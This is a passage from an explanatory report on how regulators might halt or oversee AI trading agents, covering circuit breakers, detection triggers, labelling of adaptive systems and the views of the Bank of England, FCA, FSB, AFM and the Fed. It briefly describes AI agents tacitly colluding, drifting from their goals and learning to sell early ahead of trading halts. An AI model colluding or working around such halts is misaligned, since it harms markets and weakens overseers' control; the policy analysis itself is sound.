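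The market-wide threshold can also be too high. The Citigroup error of May 2022 pushed an index of European shares just over 4% below its previous close, a fall too small to reach a 7% threshold. Tacit collusion never triggers a circuit breaker, because it works by keeping prices from moving.

A trading halt gives people time to check the news and find out whether something has broken. It does less for an unattended system, which restarts with the same policy unless someone changes it. A learner that could not sell during a halt and lost money when trading resumed may also learn to sell earlier the next time prices approach the threshold. Human traders can do this too, and economists call it the magnet effect. If many learners sold early, the fall before a halt would be steeper.

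### A halt for faulty AI models

At Sintra in June, Breeden asked whether markets need guardrails, like circuit breakers or kill switches, that would limit or stop trading across the market "if faulty AI models cause market meltdown". She raised this as a question for the work with BIS and the Bundesbank to explore, along with whether markets that use AI agents are resilient enough and whether agents' goals could include public policy objectives. Her wider concern is that agents might respond alike to the same triggers, or that their goals might drift.

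Her speech leaves the design open, and the trigger is the hardest part. A price trigger would add little to the existing circuit breakers and would not distinguish a faulty model from bad news. The authority could instead watch for many systems trading the same way at once. Suppose that in any given second each of the forty copies is equally likely to be mostly buying or mostly selling, independently of the others. At least 35 would be selling together by chance about once in 47 trading days. An exchange that watched 500 such shares would have about eleven false alarms a day.

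Those are the false alarms to expect if the systems are unrelated. When a company announces a loss, many systems sell together because they have read the news correctly, and halting them would delay an accurate price. The authority would need evidence of a fault, such as systems that keep selling after the news has passed or that sell a share with no news about it. Collecting that evidence takes time, and the forty copies can sell everything in 1.25 seconds. A person could not decide that quickly, so code would have to, with much the same problem of false alarms that a single firm faces.

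It would also be hard to tell which orders to stop. EU rules already require firms to identify the algorithm behind an order, but this doesn't show whether the algorithm learns. ESMA's definition of algorithmic trading is so broad that a halt on all algorithmic orders would stop most of the market. A narrower halt would need a label for adaptive systems, and whoever defined the label would have to decide whether it covers a fixed algorithm that uses a learned forecast, or a trader who approves an agent's proposal. A firm that expected labelled orders to be stopped first would have a reason to leave the label off.

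Retail customers' agents are harder still to recognise, because their orders may reach the exchange looking like any other customer's. The Bank's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for risks to the whole financial system, raised a related issue in November. Firms will need to establish which system initiated a transaction, whom it represented and what authority it had, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). The FCA intends to develop a framework covering the identity and delegated authority of agents that act for customers, as Legal 500 reports. If brokers passed an agent's identity on to the exchange, it could also help authorities recognise AI orders.

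The last difficulty is that some of the systems to be stopped are market makers. In the order book from the first example, buyers were bidding for 1,300 shares at the two best prices. Suppose adaptive market makers had placed 1,100 of these bids. If a halt removed them, someone selling 1,000 shares would find buyers for only 200 at those prices and would have to sell the rest much lower. A halt meant to stop a fall could then make it worse. Jakubowski (2026), in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, reports that Jonathan Hall, a member of the Financial Policy Committee, warned in November that trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity. A badly designed halt would add to the threat to liquidity. Hall had already discussed how firms' use of AI models could put financial stability at risk in *Monsters in the deep?*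 (2024).

Stopping everybody, as a circuit breaker does, avoids both the labels and the empty order book. But the only new element would then be an earlier trigger, and nobody knows how to build one. An exchange could instead start with a milder measure, as a single firm does with its own scale of responses. When an alarm sounds, it could require every adaptive system to stop learning and halve its order sizes, but let them all keep quoting. A false alarm would then do little harm, and market makers would stay in the market. The forty copies would still sell, though, because a frozen policy still sells in a falling market. If the fall continued, the exchange could stop all trading and reopen with an auction, which gives buyers a few minutes to arrive.

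### Whether present rules suffice

Nearly all the rules described so far make each firm responsible for its own algorithm. This works when a fault can be traced to one firm, but herding or tacit collusion can occur even when every firm has complied. According to Business Quarter, the Financial Policy Committee accepts this point, noting that faster movements of deposits and investments could put pressure on the system even when each agent does what its owner intended.

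The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulation among the largest economies, began a consultation on 10 June 2026 about sound practices for adopting AI. According to Business Quarter, the 12 practices cover areas including management oversight, model governance, testing and incident management. They mostly concern what happens inside a single firm, so all forty owners of the example system could follow every one and still have 200,000 shares to sell at once. Testing would still help if it included a simulated market in which many traders share the system's policy.

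Regulators differ over whether they need more powers. Nikhil Rathi, the FCA's chief executive, told the Treasury Committee on 13 October that the priority was to make full use of the regulator's existing powers, Legal 500 reports. He thought a change might eventually be needed for AI tools that give the public financial information. Breeden has been less certain, saying that authorities must keep asking whether rules that take no account of the technology are still sufficient.

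AFM comes closest to asking for something new. It calls for a debate on whether "additional possibilities to act" are appropriate if interactions between models disrupt orderly trading, though it doesn't say what these would be. It also wants supervisors to reconsider whether today's market infrastructure suits increasingly autonomous models, and to define standards of accountability before firms use trading agents at scale. It would supervise well-governed systems more predictably and opaque ones more closely. That would give firms a reason to build better systems, but many copies of a well-governed system can still sell at the same time.

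Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr warned on 16 November of herd-like trading, collusion and self-learning algorithms that could manipulate markets, according to CNA's *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system*. The Fed had just found that 87% of the contacts it surveyed named AI as a salient risk to the financial system. Their concerns were cyberattacks, complicated financing for AI companies and a fall in shares if AI earnings disappoint, so the survey doesn't show that market participants worry about trading agents.

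The Bank of England's November report says that recent incidents have shown how hard it is to align and control single agents and groups of interacting agents. But the Financial Policy Committee considers the use of agents in the most important financial functions to be limited so far, and wants safeguards to grow as firms give agents more authority. That position favours collecting information before giving anyone the power to stop AI trading. Authorities cannot yet tell which orders come from adaptive systems or how alike those systems are, and without that knowledge a targeted halt would stop the wrong traders.

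Reporting rules could supply some of this information. The FCA has confirmed that its rules on reporting major incidents will extend to significant AI failures and near misses, Legal 500 reports. But if the forty firms had all sold within their limits, none would have had a failure of its own to report. Firms would also have to report other data, such as each system's position and trades during any sharp fall in the market, so that a supervisor could add them up.
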